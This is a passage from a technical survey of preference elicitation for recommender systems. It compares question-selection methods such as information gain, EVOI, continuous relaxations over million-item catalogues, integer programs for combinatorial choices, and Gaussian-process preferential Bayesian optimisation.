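Jamieson and Nowak tested this version on 100 audio signals, using people's similarity judgments. It needed comparisons for 14.5% of all pairs when the signals were mapped in two dimensions and 18.5% in three, or roughly 700 to 900 comparisons. It ordered about 30% of pairs differently from the people's judgments. Most of this error came from the map, since a ranking based directly on the map, without any questions, still got more than 20% of pairs wrong. Features reduce the number of answers needed only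 to the extent that they describe what people care about.

A recommender doesn't need the complete ranking. If utility is linear, a system that knows the weights accurately enough can recommend an item with low regret from a catalogue of any size. The number of answers needed to reach a fixed acceptable regret can therefore depend on the number of weights, d, and the required precision without depending on the catalogue size, N.

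### Information gain

Some systems choose questions by how much they will learn about the person, without considering which item they will recommend. The usual measure is information gain, also called mutual information, which for a question with answer Y is

I = H(Y) − average of H(Y | w)

Here H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that noise in the answers would leave even if the utility weights w were known. A question therefore scores highly if the system can't predict the answer but the person would answer reliably.

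Information gain often agrees with the expected value of information (EVOI). In the five-item example with noiseless answers, both measures rank all ten pairs in the same order. "x1 or x4?" ranks first, with an information gain of almost one bit, and "x1 or x3?" ranks last, with 0.65 bits.

Information gain and expected value of information (EVOI) rank questions differently when some of the uncertainty doesn't affect the recommendation. Suppose a system is 70% sure that a person prefers restaurant A to B. It knows that C and D are worse than both, but has no idea which of those two the person prefers. Asking "C or D?" has an information gain of one bit and an EVOI of zero. Asking "A or B?" gains only 0.88 bits, but the answer can change which restaurant the system recommends.

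*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) uses information gain to locate a person's ideal point among items on a map. With m posterior samples and a map of d dimensions, calculating the information gain takes about d × m steps per pair, because it requires only the probability of each answer. Like maximising the expected utility of selection (EUS), this avoids searching for the best item after each answer. Reducing the expected error directly would take longer, because it would require drawing new samples for every possible answer to every candidate question.

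The paper also proves a limit that applies to every way of choosing pairs. If the person's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the mean squared error after t answers is at least

d × 2^(−2t/d) / (2πe)

The lower bound on the typical error halves with every d answers, where d is the number of features. Halving it therefore takes four more answers with four features and 100 more with 100 features.

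To approach this limit with less computation, Canal and colleagues look for pairs of items where the boundary between the two passes through the posterior mean and cuts across the direction in which the person's position is most uncertain. This resembles the polyhedral method but allows for wrong answers. The system computes the posterior mean and covariance once per question, then scores each pair in about d² steps, regardless of the number of samples.

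For a closely related rule that makes both answers equally likely, the paper proves that about d × log(1/ε) noiseless answers reduce the volume of the posterior to a threshold set by ε, which matches the best possible rate. The paper's bound for noisy answers has an extra term that grows with d² and with the noise. However, a posterior with a small volume can still have a large error if it is long and thin.

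The researchers tested these rules on a map of 10,000 foods, derived from almost a million human judgments of similarity. Simulated people answered 80 questions each. Both rules performed about as well as maximising information gain and clearly better than asking random questions.

Random questions, in turn, beat two earlier adaptive methods, including a version of Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm that asked each question several times and took a majority vote. The random questions had the advantage of a Bayesian update that allowed for errors in the answers. In this test, handling errors well mattered more than choosing questions adaptively. The methods ranked in the same order when the simulated people's errors followed a different model from the one the system assumed.

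### Building the best question directly

Scoring pairs one at a time is still slow for large option sets, since even 10,000 foods form about 50 million pairs. Canal and colleagues scored only a random sample of the pairs. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues instead calculate the ideal pair of points, then look for real items that resemble it.

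Their response model assumes that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. Under this model, and with a bell-shaped posterior, they construct the pair in three steps:

1. Place the midpoint of the pair at the average of the posterior, so that both answers are equally likely.
2. Separate the two points along the direction in which the person's position is most uncertain.
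3. Search for the distance between them that makes the answer most reliable.

This takes on the order of m × d² steps for m posterior samples, however many items the catalogue contains.

Finding real items that match the ideal pair is harder. The items nearest to the two ideal points may have a different midpoint and direction, so comparing them would be a different question. Nadagouda and colleagues score whole pairs by how far they depart from the ideal one, keep a fraction of them, and calculate the exact information gain for those.

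In a simulation with 100 items in ten dimensions, their method matched a full search and took less time, while a nearest-neighbour method stopped improving. With 500 items, the nearest-neighbour method did just as well, probably because a denser catalogue contains closer matches. The researchers also tested a version for high dimensions on summaries of Reddit posts, each described by 128 features, for one randomly chosen user. It predicted the user's choices about as well as a full search and chose questions much faster.

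But the filter still has to process every pair. For a million items with ten features, one pass over all 500 billion pairs would take more than an hour on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Computing the ideal question takes little computation at any scale, so the bottleneck is matching it to a real pair.

When answers are noiseless and only one question is left, asking about invented items can't raise the best possible expected value of information (EVOI). But it can raise information gain, because a fixed catalogue may contain no pair that splits the posterior in the most informative way.

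### When to learn the whole utility function

Learning the whole utility function wastes questions if the system only has to recommend one option from a known set. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared ALEC with a standard design that chooses comparisons to estimate every option's score accurately. With 15 options, medium noise and 30 comparisons, ALEC found the best option in 68.2% of simulated sessions. The standard design found it in 60.6%, no better than random questions at 61.4%. The standard design did well on measures of the overall ranking, as intended, but it used questions on options that were already unlikely to be the best.

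Learning the weights more precisely is worthwhile if the system will use them again. Someone looking for a flat may search for months while new listings appear every day, and weights learned from last month's flats still apply to this month's. A question can therefore improve later recommendations even if it can't improve today's. The extra precision is also useful if a company wants to group customers by taste or design a new product. EVOI could in principle account for later uses by averaging over future option sets, but the designer would have to predict what those sets will contain.

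Information gain can also help within a single decision, because it can be high for a question whose answer becomes useful only after later questions. In Boutilier's ring of outcomes, for example, the planner's first question has an EVOI of zero but an information gain of one bit, the maximum for a question with two options. Less useful questions can also score one bit, so information gain doesn't replace planning.

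A designer can't use bits alone to decide when to stop asking questions, because a gain of 0.2 bits might be worth a great deal or nothing. With EVOI, the designer can compare the expected gain from a question with the value of the person's time, if both are in the same units.

### Planning several questions ahead

In 2002, Boutilier formulated the whole conversation as one planning problem, but it was too hard to solve exactly. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in the Go program AlphaGo. The search concentrates computation on the current position and its most promising continuations.

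Before each question, the system builds a tree of possible future questions by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current posterior, follow the branches that look most promising until reaching a point with an untried question.
2. Add that question to the tree.
3. Fill the rest of the interview with random questions, predict the answers from the posterior, and calculate how much the whole sequence would reduce the posterior's variance.
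4. Add this result to the record of every question on the path.

To choose a branch in step 1, the system adds a bonus to each question's average result. The bonus is larger for questions it has tried less often, so a question with one unlucky simulation can be tried again. When the computing budget runs out, the system asks the first question with the highest average.

Every simulated interview requires a new posterior, so updating has to be fast. Wang and colleagues approximate the posterior with a standard distribution over weights that sum to one, and adjust its parameters to fit the answers, which takes less than a second. They tested the update separately on eight real datasets, against a method that treats answers as strict constraints. On the smallest dataset, with 14 options, the strict method ordered slightly more pairs correctly when all the answers were right (95.9% against 93.6%)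 but fewer when 30% were wrong (79.9% against 85.6%).

The researchers then compared tree search with random questions and five other rules, two of which looked two questions ahead. The simulated problems had six to ten options and two to five criteria, and the interviews had up to eight questions. On average, tree search left the least uncertainty about the weights, about which option in each pair the person preferred, and about each option's rank. Its advantage generally grew with the number of questions, as expected if planning were the cause.

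The study measured uncertainty rather than regret, so it doesn't establish how much better the final recommendations would be. The problems were also tiny. Ten options form 45 pairs, which allow about nine trillion sequences of eight different questions. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs, and the search must simulate each possible first question once before it can favour the better ones. At a tenth of a second per simulation, that takes about 14 hours. A designer could give the search a short list of good questions from greedy search or query iteration, but in problems like Boutilier's ring, a list based on immediate value might omit the question that planning would find.

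## 2019 to 2020: a million items and sets too large to list

Greedy search and query iteration are fast enough for hundreds of items, but their computing time grows with the size of the option set. An online bookshop can have thousands of times as many items as the largest database Viappiani and Boutilier tested, and a product that customers assemble from parts can have more permitted versions than any computer could list.

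### Why a pass through the catalogue is slow

Greedy search needs the utility of every item under every particle. For a million items and 500 particles, that is 500 million numbers. With 50 features per item, calculating them takes 25 billion multiplications, which the system has to repeat whenever it draws new particles. Choosing a slate of five then takes about 12.5 billion further steps. At a billion steps per second, the person would wait more than half a minute for each question. A modern workstation is faster, but each question would still occupy the whole machine for many seconds for one person.

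Query iteration takes less computation when utility is linear, because it needs only the average weights. One scan of a million items with 50 features takes 50 million multiplications, or about 0.05 seconds. The method scans the catalogue once per option in each round, and designers usually run it from several starting slates. For pairs, three rounds from ten starting slates take 60 scans, or about three seconds.

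### Free vectors in place of items

Vendrov and colleagues use a continuous relaxation that does most of the calculation without the catalogue. It treats each option on a slate as a list of d numbers that can take any values. The system adjusts these numbers until the slate makes a good question, and then looks for real items.

The method looks for the slate with the highest expected posterior utility (EPU), which also has the highest expected value of information (EVOI). Three matrices describe the calculation:

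- U has m rows, one for each particle, and each row lists that particle's d utility weights.
- X has k columns, one for each option on the slate.
- Y has k columns, one for the recommendation that would follow each answer.

The product UX gives the utility of each option to each sampled person. Applying the logistic model to each row turns these utilities into choice probabilities, where P_ij is the probability that person i picks option j. The product UY gives the utility of each recommendation to each person. Then

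EPU = (1/m) × Σ P_ij × (UY)_ij

where the sum runs over all m people and all k options. If Y holds the best real recommendation for each answer, this is exactly the EPU of the slate under the sampled particles.

Every part of the formula changes smoothly with the numbers in X and Y, so the system can use gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change in each number would affect EPU, adjusts all the numbers slightly to raise EPU, and repeats. Software for training neural networks does this automatically. With 500 particles, slates of five and 50 features, each matrix product takes 125,000 multiplications, regardless of how many items the shop sells.

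The vectors need a limit on their length. Without one, the system could double the EPU by doubling every number in Y, which amounts to inventing better products.

### Returning to real items

The finished vectors describe products that probably don't exist. Replacing each one with the most similar real item can ruin the question, because the two real items might differ mainly in a feature that reveals nothing useful. Nadagouda and colleagues had the same problem when they matched ideal pairs to real ones.

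Vendrov and colleagues use the replacement step from the equivalence theorem instead. For each imaginary option, the system retrieves the real item it would recommend if the person picked that option. With noiseless answers, this can't make the question worse. If two answers lead to the same item, the system takes the next-best item for one of them, so it never shows a slate with only one distinct option.

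The earlier five-item example shows the difference between the two remedies. If answers are noiseless and no free vector may be longer than 1, the best imaginary pair is (0.32, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.32), which are equally good at w = 0.5.

| Imaginary option | Average w if the person picks it | Retrieved item | Most similar item |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.32, 0.95) | 0.25 | x1 | x1 |
| (0.95, 0.32) | 0.75 | x4 | x2 |

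Retrieval finds the best question, x1 and x4, while similarity finds a slightly worse one, x1 and x2. The imaginary pair has an expected utility of selection (EUS) of 0.79, compared with 0.674 for the best real question, so the EUS reached during the search does not indicate the EUS of a real question.

### Four versions and three ways to start

The four versions of the method differ in how often they consult the catalogue.

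ContFree uses the catalogue only at the end. The equivalence theorem justifies using the same vectors for the slate and the recommendations, so ContFree maximises the EUS of k imaginary options. With noiseless answers, each step moves an option towards the average tastes of the sampled people who would pick it. This makes ContFree a gradual version of query iteration that doesn't use the catalogue at each step.

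ContAlter alternates between improving the slate by gradient ascent, with the recommendations held fixed, and retrieving the best real recommendation for each answer. ContDeepRetr retrieves real recommendations at every gradient step, which is more accurate but much slower. ContReg adds a penalty that grows with the distance from each imaginary option to the nearest real item, so it also has to search the catalogue at every step.

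Gradient ascent climbs to the top of whichever hill it starts on, and EPU has many hills. Vendrov and colleagues therefore usually ran each search from ten starting slates, which they generated in one of three ways:

- Random vectors.
- A balanced slate, on which each option would attract about the same number of sampled people. Its options can be imaginary.
- The favourite items of k randomly chosen particles, which Viappiani and Boutilier had used to start query iteration.

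A system can also show these sampled favourites to the person directly, without any optimisation. Vendrov and colleagues tested this as a separate method, and it performed well against the others.

### Simulations with up to 200,000 books

In all the experiments on complete items, simulated people answered according to the logistic model. The first experiment used artificial data, with 5,000 items and 100 sets of utility weights in ten dimensions, both drawn from normal distributions. Regret started at 10.45. ContAlter needed five pairwise comparisons to reduce average regret over 20 trials to 1.0, while greedy search, query iteration and sampled favourites each needed seven.

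This advantage did not come from a better first question. ContAlter's first question had an EVOI of 3.27, the same as sampled favourites and slightly below query iteration's 3.33. Exhaustive search reached 3.36 but had the lowest regret only for the first few questions. A difference of two questions is at most suggestive, since there were only 20 trials.

The second experiment used 1,682 films from MovieLens, a film-rating site, with ten features learned from users' ratings. The researchers ran 100 trials. The table shows how many pairwise comparisons each method needed to reduce regret from just under 0.3 to 0.03.

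| Method | Questions |
|---|---|
| Sampled favourites | 5 |
| ContAlter | 6 |
| Query iteration | 6 |
| Greedy search | 6 |
| Exhaustive search | 6 |
| Best pair among the five films with the highest expected utility | 9 |

Sampled favourites came first even though the EVOI of its first question was at most 0.073, against 0.083 for ContAlter. Exhaustive search similarly failed to keep an early lead, which Vendrov and colleagues attribute to myopia, since it chooses each question without planning for later ones. Once a method's questions are reasonably good, raising their EVOI further may therefore not reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. With slates of five, the leading methods needed three or four questions.

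The third experiment used Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Each trial had 200,000 random books with 50 learned features, and the system's belief about the person consisted of 100 sampled users. The gradient methods did badly when they started from random vectors. They did better from balanced slates but still lagged behind the other methods, and the EVOI of their first question was about 0.076, against 0.089 for the others. They became competitive only when they started from sampled favourites.

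Vendrov and colleagues suspect that the books form structures in the 50-dimensional space that a balanced slate misses. The gradient steps produced little detectable improvement in the experiment because the starting slates were already competitive as questions.

### Running times with a million books

The next table gives the average time in seconds to choose one question on a 12-core workstation. The first two rows use films and the rest use books.

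| Items | Particles | Slate size | Greedy | ContAlter | ContFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,682 | 943 | 2 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.88 |
| 1,682 | 943 | 5 | 0.04 | 2.71 | 0.95 |
| 200,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.14 | 2.24 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.77 | 2.54 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 2 | 4.26 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 5 | 17.62 | 3.14 | 1.00 |

The gradient methods, ContAlter and ContFree, took almost the same time for a million books as for 1,682 films. To choose a slate of five from a million books, greedy search took 17.6 seconds, ContAlter took 3.1 seconds and ContFree took 1.0 second. Exhaustive search took more than a day even for pairs of films.

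Greedy search is faster than ContAlter in the first four rows, including the only row with 200,000 books. In the largest test of question quality, greedy search was 16 times faster than ContAlter, and the gradient methods were competitive only when they started from a slate found by another method. The relaxation saves time only when both the catalogue and the number of particles are large.

The speed and quality results come from different conditions. The times are for balanced starting slates, which gave uncompetitive results on Goodreads. The experiments with a million books report time but not regret. Starting from sampled favourites would add some time, although a system that uses the same particles for every new user could find each particle's favourite in advance.

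The table leaves out query iteration, which Vendrov and colleagues describe as unable to scale to large option sets. By the count above, at a billion steps per second, query iteration would take about three seconds for pairs from a million books, which is similar to ContAlter's time.

### What 100 sampled users can show

In the Goodreads experiment, the system represented its belief about the person as a list of 100 sampled users, so it wasn't searching among all possible tastes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a handful of answers is enough in general to find a good book among 200,000.

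Vendrov and colleagues don't state whether the simulated person was on that list. If they were, the system only had to work out which of the 100 users it was talking to. Seven noiseless pairwise comparisons can distinguish up to 128 people, so seven well-chosen questions would be enough to identify the person and recommend their favourite book, however many books the shop sold. With 500 sampled users, it would take nine. The experiment used noisy logistic answers, which would raise these numbers somewhat.

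The 100 users also have at most 100 favourite books in total. The other 199,900 books can matter only as compromises while the system is still unsure. Finding a favourite that is equally likely to be any of 200,000 items takes at least 18 pairwise comparisons under the counting bound, but in this experiment almost none of the books could be any listed user's favourite.

If the person wasn't on the list, five answers that each halve it would leave about three other users, and the system would base its recommendation on their average tastes. Low regret would then show that Goodreads readers are similar enough for a few of them to stand in for a new reader. That would be useful to know, but it would not show how the number of questions grows with the number of books.

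The film experiment raises the same doubt. It used 943 particles, and the dataset has 943 users. If the simulated people came from those users, their exact weights were probably among the particles, and ten noiseless comparisons would be enough to identify any one person's weights.

The experiments are therefore good evidence about computing time but weak evidence about how many answers the method needs. A stronger test would draw the simulated person from users the system had never seen and generate new particles as answers came in.

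### Fast retrieval as another route

The relaxation avoids scanning the catalogue during the search. A second approach makes each scan much faster. When utility is linear, the best recommendation after an answer is the item x with the highest v·x, where v is the updated average weight vector. Recommender systems routinely solve this problem, usually without checking every item.

Systems with large catalogues use an index for approximate nearest-neighbour search. A common design, HNSW, links each item to similar items in a network. A search starts at some item, moves to whichever linked item is closest to the target, and stops when no link leads closer. The search visits a small fraction of the catalogue and usually finds the best item or one nearly as good. *LongRetriever* (2025) describes the standard arrangement. The system indexes all the item vectors in advance and calculates only the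 user's vector during a visit. It then finds the nearest items in a time that grows more slowly than the number of items.

These indexes often look for the smallest distance, while elicitation needs the largest dot product, but one extra coordinate converts one problem into the other. Let M be the length of the longest item vector. Add the coordinate √(M² − |x|²) to each item x and a zero to v. The squared distance between them is then

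|v|² + M² − 2 v·x

so the nearest item is the one with the largest dot product.

With such an index, each round of query iteration needs k averages over the particles and k quick lookups, so its running time hardly depends on N. Sampled favourites need only k lookups. Greedy search gains less, because the value of adding an item to a slate depends on how many sampled people would prefer it to the options already there, and a single dot product can't compute that.

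Some retrieval systems already come close to this. *Distributional Approximate Nearest Neighbour Search for Uncertainty-Aware Retrieval* (2026) represents each user by a probability distribution, draws one vector from it, and looks up the nearest items, in order to give little-known items a chance of appearing. Repeating the draw for each place on a slate would produce the sampled-favourites method. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), software agents that ask shoppers about their preferences search the catalogue with an HNSW index.

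Fast lookup doesn't require linear utility either. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search under Neural Similarity Metric for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2022) searches a network of similar items in the same way, but scores each one with a neural network instead of a dot product. An elicitation system would have to average that score over all the particles at every item it visited, because it could no longer average the weights first.

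An approximate index can miss the best item, which would weaken the guarantees for query iteration. The loss would probably be small compared with the errors from using a few hundred particles.

### Comparing a few attributes at a time

Complete items can be hard to compare. Two car configurations may differ in dozens of ways, and a person may not have seen either of two films. Vendrov and colleagues therefore also studied partial comparisons, such as "comedy or drama?", which mention only a few attributes.

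The system interprets the answer by assuming that the person imagines two items that are the same in every other respect. In the linear model, everything the question leaves out then cancels, so preferring comedy to drama is evidence that the weight on comedy is larger than the weight on drama. But real people may imagine other differences too, such as price and size when they are asked about a truck and a coupé.

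The number of possible partial comparisons depends on the number of attributes, not the size of the catalogue. With 100 attributes, a system could check all 4,950 questions that compare one attribute with another. There are 3.9 million possible slates of four from these attributes, and the number rises steeply when each option can combine several attributes.

ContPartial adapts the relaxation to these larger problems. During the search, an option can have any amount of each attribute between 0 and 1. If each option in the finished question should mention p attributes, a penalty pushes its p largest values towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The penalty starts almost negligible and grows by 10% at each of 100 steps, ending about 14,000 times as strong. This lets the search explore mixtures first and makes it settle on definite attributes later. Finally, the system sets the p largest values to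 1 and the others to 0.

The test used 10,307 films, 100 descriptive tags and a belief made up of 100,000 users. For slates of up to four single attributes, ContPartial came close to the best possible question and beat a greedy method that added attributes one by one. With larger slates and several attributes per option, the greedy method was better. The test measured only the EVOI of the first question, so it doesn't show how many partial comparisons it takes to find a good film.

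One of the chosen tags, "predictable", separates film-watchers well, but Vendrov and colleagues note that people who enjoy such films probably wouldn't describe their taste that way.

Tags like "funny" are also a problem because no catalogue records how funny a film is. In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) learn what such words mean from the tags users have given films. They train a simple classifier on the learned film features to separate films that have the tag from films that don't. The classifier's output depends on a direction in feature space, and the system scores a film as funnier the further it lies along that direction.

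The system can then show a slate and ask whether the person would like something funnier or less funny. It can also ask the person to pick a favourite from the slate and then say how that item should differ. If few people have used a tag, or they have used it inconsistently, the tag's direction is less certain and the answer changes the posterior less.

### Later work with large catalogues

Later studies have not filled the gap in the Goodreads evidence. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) used datasets with 209,172 films and 412,325 music products, but kept only the 1,000 most common items and 100 most common attributes from each. Its questions have the form "Do you like science fiction?"

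The study suggests a way to calculate EVOI without maintaining a posterior or going through the items. Neural networks learn from records of earlier conversations to predict the person's next answer and the utility of the eventual recommendation, and the system calculates EVOI from these two predictions. In the simulations, this was usually faster than Bayesian updating and led to recommendations that were as good or better. The method needs records that cover the questions the system might ask. The study's records came from asking simulated users random questions, which a company could hardly do with its customers.

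YouTube Music asks new users about artists, but it doesn't use EVOI. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen on which people scroll through artists and select the ones they like. The system scores each artist by the predicted probability that the person will select it, plus a multiple of how much it widens the range of artists covered so far. This takes one calculation per artist and no search over possible recommendations. The study measured how many artists people saw and selected, so it can't show whether questions chosen by EVOI would have led to better recommendations.

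### Sets defined by constraints

A catalogue of a million books can be listed, but some option sets are so large that they can only be defined by rules. Suppose a committee can fund any selection from 100 projects that fits its budget. If the budget covers half the total cost, there are about 2⁹⁹ permitted selections. That is a 30-digit number, too many for any system to store, index or score one by one.

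A system can still find the best selection for known utility weights when there are too many selections to list. This is an integer program, a problem of choosing whole-number quantities under linear constraints. Commercial software often solves such problems quickly by ruling out huge groups of selections at once. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016) had earlier used integer programs for elicitation, to build slates of diverse products. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (2017) extended the approach to products with numerical features, but neither method keeps a posterior.

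Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, use a posterior for such problems. They represent it as a bell curve over the weights and draw 100 new samples from it after every answer. To save time, they group the samples into 20 clusters and use the centre of each.

They choose questions by expected regret instead of EVOI. The pairwise expected regret of recommending x when y was available is

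PER(x, y) = average over the sampled weights w of max(0, u(y; w) − u(x; w))

The system finds the selection x with the smallest maximum pairwise expected regret, then asks the person to compare x with the selection y that produces that maximum. This is a probabilistic version of the "current solution" strategy from minimax regret.

The method is also closely related to greedy search. With noiseless answers, PER(x, y) equals the amount by which adding y to a slate of x alone would raise EUS, so the rival is the option that greedy search would add next. In the five-item example, x2 has the smallest maximum PER, 0.112, and its rival is x1, so both methods produce the same question.

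The difficulty is that both x and y range over 2⁹⁹ selections. Bourdache and colleagues solve the problem by keeping a short list of rivals:

1. Begin the list with the best selection for each of the 20 cluster centres.
2. Solve an integer program to find the x with the smallest maximum expected regret against the rivals on the list.
3. Solve a second integer program to find the worst rival for that x among all permitted selections.
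4. If this rival is already on the list, ask the person to compare it with x. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The regret in step 2 is at most the true minimum, because the list leaves out most rivals, and the regret in step 3 is at least the true minimum, because it covers every rival. When the worst rival is already on the list, the two figures are equal, so x is the best answer for those samples. The list usually needs to contain only a tiny fraction of the selections before this happens.

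Integer programs of this kind allow only linear formulas, and max(0, …) isn't linear. The researchers scale all utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and add a variable b for each sampled w, which must be either 0 or 1:

b ≥ u(y; w) − u(x; w) and b ≤ u(y; w) − u(x; w) + 1

The first constraint forces b to be 1 if y is better than x, and the second forces it to be 0 if y is worse. The regret is then b × (u(y; w) − u(x; w)). This still multiplies two unknowns, b and u(y; w), so a new variable p replaces their product, with the constraints p ≤ b, p ≤ u(y; w) and p ≥ b + u(y; w) − 1.

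### Simulated choices among 2⁹⁹ selections

Bourdache and colleagues tested the method on 50 random problems, each with 100 items to select from and five objectives, so five weights described the person's tastes. They scored each recommendation by its utility as a fraction of the best achievable, and stopped after at most 15 questions. The system took about four seconds on average between questions.

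| Wrong answers | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | at least 0.98 |
| 16% | at least 0.98 |
| 24% | at least 0.96 |

An earlier method that assumed error-free answers did much worse than the Bayesian method at the highest noise level. It used fewer questions, but its score never exceeded 0.94 and was 0.9 or lower in three-quarters of the problems. From the sixth question on, the Bayesian method scored at least 0.95 in three-quarters of the problems.

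Singling out one of 2⁹⁹ equally likely favourites would take at least 99 pairwise comparisons. Here, 15 or fewer were enough because the selections shared five weights and the system only had to find a nearly optimal one.

However, the simulated people were unusual because each cared about only one of the five objectives. The researchers chose such people because the first recommendation suits them badly, which gives the method more to correct. The system had no information that each person had only one priority, so it couldn't exploit this. But the results cover only five kinds of person and don't show how well the method would serve someone with mixed priorities.

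A second problem was to assign 50 people to five shared resources. Questions took one to two seconds, and the average score was about 0.86 or higher from the fourth question on.

Query iteration could in principle work on these sets too. For each possible answer, its replacement step finds the best selection under the average weights that would follow from that answer. Because those weights are known, this is an ordinary integer program. A query with two options would need two such programs per round, without the extra variables that expected regret requires.

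### Preparing the options in advance

Four seconds per question is tolerable, but harder problems can take far longer. The 2017 method solves two optimisation problems for every question. Defresne, Mandi and Guns timed it on planning delivery routes in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025). It took 0.24 seconds per question with 10 stops and 52 seconds with 20, and with 100 stops it failed to finish within five minutes.

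Their own system generates 10,000 random options before the conversation starts and draws every question from this pool. To generate the pool quickly, it ignores some of the constraints, so the person may see options that aren't allowed. A route might collect less than the required minimum of prizes, but a person can still compare it with another route. The system solves the full problem only once, for the final recommendation. Vendrov and colleagues also relax the option set, but they convert the result to real items before showing it.

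The system fits 25 weight vectors to the answers, starting from different points, and treats variation among them as uncertainty instead of computing a posterior. Early on, it favors options whose scores vary across the 25 vectors, and later it favors options with high scores. It also sorts the pool into clusters and draws the two options in each pair from different clusters. Without this step, the two options were nearly alike in 98% of pairs, and final regret on the routing task was 13.5% instead of 0.5%.

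Choosing a question took 0.05 seconds even with 100 stops, after less than 20 minutes of preparation. In tests with 20 simulated users who sometimes made mistakes, the new method needed 20 questions to bring average regret below 10% for routes with 10 stops, while the 2017 method needed 66. For configuring a computer from about 60,000 permitted combinations, the new method chose each question more than 100 times faster than the 2017 method but needed almost as many questions (50 compared with 51).

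## 2017 to 2026: continuous option spaces

A computer-generated fire might have five settings that control how its particles look and move. Each setting can take any value within a range, so there are infinitely many possible fires and no finite list to search. Utility is also unlikely to be linear in the settings, because sparks can move too slowly or too fast to look real. Few people could score a fire out of 100, but most can say which of two looks better. Ryzhov (2026) points out in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* that hearing aids, artificial limbs and robot controllers raise the same problem.

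### A distribution over whole utility functions

In the linear model, the unknown is a list of d weights. Here it is the whole utility function u, and the usual prior is a Gaussian process. Under this prior, the utilities of any finite set of options have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses the mean of each utility, often zero, and a kernel k, which gives the covariance between the utilities of any two options. A common kernel is

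k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / (2ℓ²))

where |x − y| is the distance between the options' settings and ℓ is the length scale. Take a single dial that runs from 0 to 1, with ℓ = 0.2. Two positions 0.1 apart have utilities with a correlation of 0.88, and two positions 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.04. An answer about one fire therefore says a lot about similar fires and almost nothing about very different ones.

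The linear model is a special case. If the weights are independent and standard normal, the covariance between w·x and w·y is x·y, so the kernel is k(x, y) = x·y. With this kernel, an answer gives information about options at any distance from those compared. A nonlinear model is more flexible, but each answer gives information about a smaller range of options.

Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani combined this prior with pairwise comparisons in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005). They used the probit response model:

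P(person picks x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The model follows from adding normally distributed errors to the utilities, just as the logistic model follows from adding Gumbel errors. The two curves have similar shapes. If the better option's utility is higher by σ, the person picks the worse one 16% of the time. Some researchers give each option its own error with standard deviation λ, in which case σ = √2·λ.

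### Why the posterior needs an approximation

Multiplying a bell curve by Φ produces a lopsided curve, so after even one answer the posterior is no longer a Gaussian process. Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with one in three steps:

1. Find the most probable utilities of the options shown so far, given the prior and all the answers.
2. Measure how sharply the posterior falls away from that peak in each direction.
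3. Use the bell curve with the same peak and the same curvature there.

The kernel then extends the result to every other option, which gives a mean and a variance for fires the person has never seen. Variational inference, a common alternative, fits the bell curve to the whole posterior instead of matching it at the peak.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the maximum of a function when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far and uses it to decide where to measure next. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to cases where people can compare options but cannot give the function's value for each one.

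"Preferential Bayesian Optimization" (2017) fitted a Gaussian process to pairs of options and scored each option by its average probability of beating a random rival. The highest-scoring option also has the highest utility. One of the paper's rules for choosing questions draws a function from the posterior and includes the highest-scoring option under that function in the next pair, much like the sampled favourites in earlier methods.

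Another of their rules selects pairs for which the probability of each answer is uncertain, because more answers reduce that uncertainty. Like information gain, it avoids pairs whose outcome is hard to predict only because the two options are nearly tied.

Astudillo and colleagues object that the score requires averaging over the whole space of rival options, which becomes intractable even in a moderate number of dimensions. They also point out that most rules researchers proposed in these years were heuristics, with no argument that the questions would improve the final recommendation.

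### EUS returns as EUBO

Viappiani and Boutilier had already supplied such an argument for finite option sets, where the slate with the highest expected utility of selection (EUS) is also a best question if answers are noiseless. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues brought the idea to continuous spaces in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*. They called the noiseless EUS of a pair the expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

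EUBO(x, y) = expected value of max(u(x), u(y))

Astudillo and colleagues extended EUBO to slates of any size and called the result qEUBO, where q is the number of options. When answers are noiseless, a slate with the highest qEUBO is again "one-step optimal", meaning that no other slate would make a better last question.

Avoiding the search for the best recommendation after each answer saves even more work here than in a catalogue, because the search would cover infinitely many options. For a pair, EUBO also has a formula. Let μ_x and μ_y be the posterior means, δ their difference μ_x − μ_y, and θ the standard deviation of u(x) − u(y). Then

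EUBO(x, y) = μ_y + δ·Φ(δ/θ) + θ·φ(δ/θ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The formula favours pairs with high means and pairs whose difference is uncertain. Because it changes smoothly with the settings, the system can find a good pair by gradient ascent.

The earlier limit on the loss from logistic noise also applies to EUBO. For the probit model, Lin and colleagues prove a limit of about 0.30σ. Their proof uses a loose bound on the tail of the normal distribution, and directly maximising the expected loss z·Φ(−z/σ) lowers the limit to 0.17σ.

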